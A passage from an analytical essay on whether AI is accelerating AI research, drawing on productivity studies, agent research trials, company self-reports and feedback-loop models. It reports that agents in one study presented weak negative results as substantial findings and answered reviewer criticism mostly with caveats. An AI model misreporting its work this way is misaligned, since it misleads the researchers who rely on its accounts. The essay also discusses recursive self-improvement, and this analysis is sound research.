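| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
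| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so about a sixth of the gain in coding activity reached released software. After the commit stage, the largest drop was from a 150% gain in pull requests to a 50% gain in projects. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so more than a quarter of its gain reached released software. Newer tools added more releases, but they don't seem to have improved that share.

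Demirer and colleagues attribute the losses to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, so each is a poor substitute for the other. In the equal-weight formula that gave the caps on the gain from unlimited researchers with fixed computing power, a value of 0.25 would cap the gain at 26%. Their model has several stages, so the 26% cap doesn't carry over exactly, but the low elasticity implies that writing far more code would achieve little unless the later stages sped up too.

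More of the gain may be lost after software is released. The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

That omission matters for AI research, because a laboratory doesn't have to release a tool to benefit from it. A script that one researcher uses for an afternoon may save a day of work, so pass-through to the next model could be higher than to public releases. It could also be lower, since a new training method has to work at full scale without making the model worse at something else.

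### From engineering to research results

Faster programming helps a laboratory, but someone still has to turn the code into discoveries. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

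The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach. They finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

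Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or its scaffold was to blame. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's answer to a question they had spent months answering themselves, and could easily have preferred their own approach. Six days is a tight limit too, though the unused budget suggests that more time alone wouldn't have prevented the failures.

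The usual alternative, sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, has serious faults too. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The results imply that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

Agents do much better when people have already chosen the goal and how to score it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

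The agents designed every experiment themselves rather than only writing code. Their method produced an excellent result by its own measure, but it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and little of the gain reached the systems Anthropic builds, at least at first.

The size of a measured speed-up also depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and don't represent speed-ups in real training.

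METR gave agents a starting point with much less left to improve. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, which works out at about 4.4% each. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and budgets of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. (Kirgis and colleagues mention a report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat a human baseline on the same contest using a large automated search, so the budget or the method may explain part of this.)

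Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly, progress speeds up once, and people are back to picking the high apples. For gains to chain, some of the easy improvements would have to make the agent itself more capable, so that it could reach harder ones. The contrast between Anthropic's test and the speedrun fits an agent limited to easy improvements fairly well, but both tests fixed the agents' abilities in advance, so no improvement could have made any agent more capable.

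### What the companies report about themselves

The most direct evidence on AI research comes from the companies doing it. They choose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality.

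The 80% figure is AI's share of the code, not a measure of how much faster research goes. Suppose engineers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now does 80% of this writing instantly. That saves 24% of their time, so they work about 1.3 times as fast. If they spend some of the saved time checking the code, the gain is smaller. It is larger if they also use AI for the other 70% of their work, or attempt projects they wouldn't have started without it, as Anthropic says they do.

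In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let people produce around four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to have been somewhat lower. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. The survey may therefore overstate AI's current effect, but a test for full automation may give warning too late.

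Anthropic also looked for signs of better research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than the 64% itself, because Anthropic picked the first set of moments for the researchers' poor choices.

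OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives a comparable account. It says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time.

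The 3.1 figure measures how long OpenAI's agents run, converted into eight-hour days, so an agent that works for eight hours and produces nothing useful still counts as a full workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as more than three days of research output per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it better, as showing how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

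Spending on agents rose even more steeply. The median researcher by agent usage went from modest use in January to more than $600 of model use a day by mid-August. Willison guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model greatly increased the use of AI in research within weeks, which is the first step a chain of gains would need. But more use doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI doesn't report how many resulted.

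OpenAI reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of researchers' use of agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit the rest of the work. Anthropic says this is already happening, with human code review as a new bottleneck.

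Both companies' figures show AI doing far more of the work than before. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. The research must also produce a better model, and that model must speed up further research enough to keep the process going.

### From research to the next model

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop must be for progress to accelerate by itself. They divide the loop into three links: a better model raises effective research effort, more effort makes training algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a better model. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1, so one weak link can hold back the loop even when the other two are strong.

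They fill in the numbers as follows:

1. The return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency was roughly tripling each year, and so were research staff and chips. (This quantity is the returns ratio, r.)
2. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. They infer this from how the index rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute.
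3. The effect of a better model on research effort is the unknown. With r at 1, the loop breaks even if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, which gives their threshold of 15% per index point.

For the third link, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They estimate a gain of 9% per point, assuming that the older model gave engineers no speed-up and the newer one gave them the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's survey. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about half, short of the doubling needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required about a ninefold gain over those 16 points.

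The fourfold figure probably overstates AI's effect. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, or about 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Research effort also includes the chips used for experiments, as well as researchers' labour. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a 9% gain in labour raises the total by about 3%.

The threshold is uncertain and could also be lower. Chan and colleagues used values of r from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.2, the required gain falls from 15% per point to 13%, and at 1.9 it falls to 8%, so the estimated 9% would be just enough. The two papers are compatible because Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold faster pace starts from full automation, and a loop that is too weak now could be strong enough by then.

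An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. Suppose, for illustration, that AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. The gain would be about 4% per point at first and nearly 18% per point over the last six, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, though nobody has measured it model by model.

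I think the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for its answer. Most corrections to the 9% lower it, so the calculation is moderately good evidence that the loop has not been self-sustaining so far, but it provides little evidence about next year. Two of the paper's authors, in a note published by METR, call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

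If the product of the links passed 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half of the compute in training and AI can improve only one of them, training can't become more than twice as efficient. Some processes also start close to their limit. AI can at most double the speed of code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity.

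A growth spurt would look like the start of an explosion to anyone measuring the process that AI was improving. The researchers suggest recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI. They expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, than in designing new architectures.

### What else was changing

As AI has become better at research, the other inputs to AI development have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and staff at leading companies two- to threefold a year. The computing power used for notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. These increases would have produced better models even if AI had not helped with the research.

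OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025. This coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that devotes much more computing power to agents will get more work out of them even if each agent is no better than before.

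More chips are a confounder for a loop that runs on software alone, but in the wider loop they may be one of the effects. Better AI earns revenue and attracts investment, which pays for chips, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues describe such a loop for single companies and for whole economies. But investors currently fund much of the spending because they expect future gains, so the money can arrive before the improvement that is supposed to have caused it. Local opposition can also interrupt the loop. In the US, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

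Anthropic presents the trend in task length as a sign of acceleration. The length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. A one-time speed-up would also produce a change from one steady rate to a faster one, and rising investment could have caused it. Anthropic lists three of its models, which could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. By these figures, the length doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but the figures give no evidence that the growth rate rose during the year when Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding.

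Tests with a maximum score cause the opposite problem, because they can make steady progress look like fading progress. Suppose a system fails 40% of a benchmark's questions and halves its failures every six months. Its score goes from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5 while the system improves at a constant rate. Faulty questions can lower the highest achievable score below 100%. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that tests meant to challenge AI for years are now saturated within months. METR's tasks have the same limitation, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what the tasks could measure.

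A laboratory could get much closer to an answer by randomly assigning successive models to comparable teams, keeping their chips and staff fixed, and counting the improvements that survive in the next full-scale training run. If the gain in research speed from each new model stayed above the threshold for several generations, that would be good evidence of a chain. A single large gain followed by smaller ones would point to a one-time speed-up or a growth spurt. Such trials would be expensive, and leading companies may not want to withhold their best model from half their researchers.

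Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to start on one part of the problem: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be guesses, but these managers decide every week which experiments go ahead. The companies could also publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI agents for research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending on these agents.
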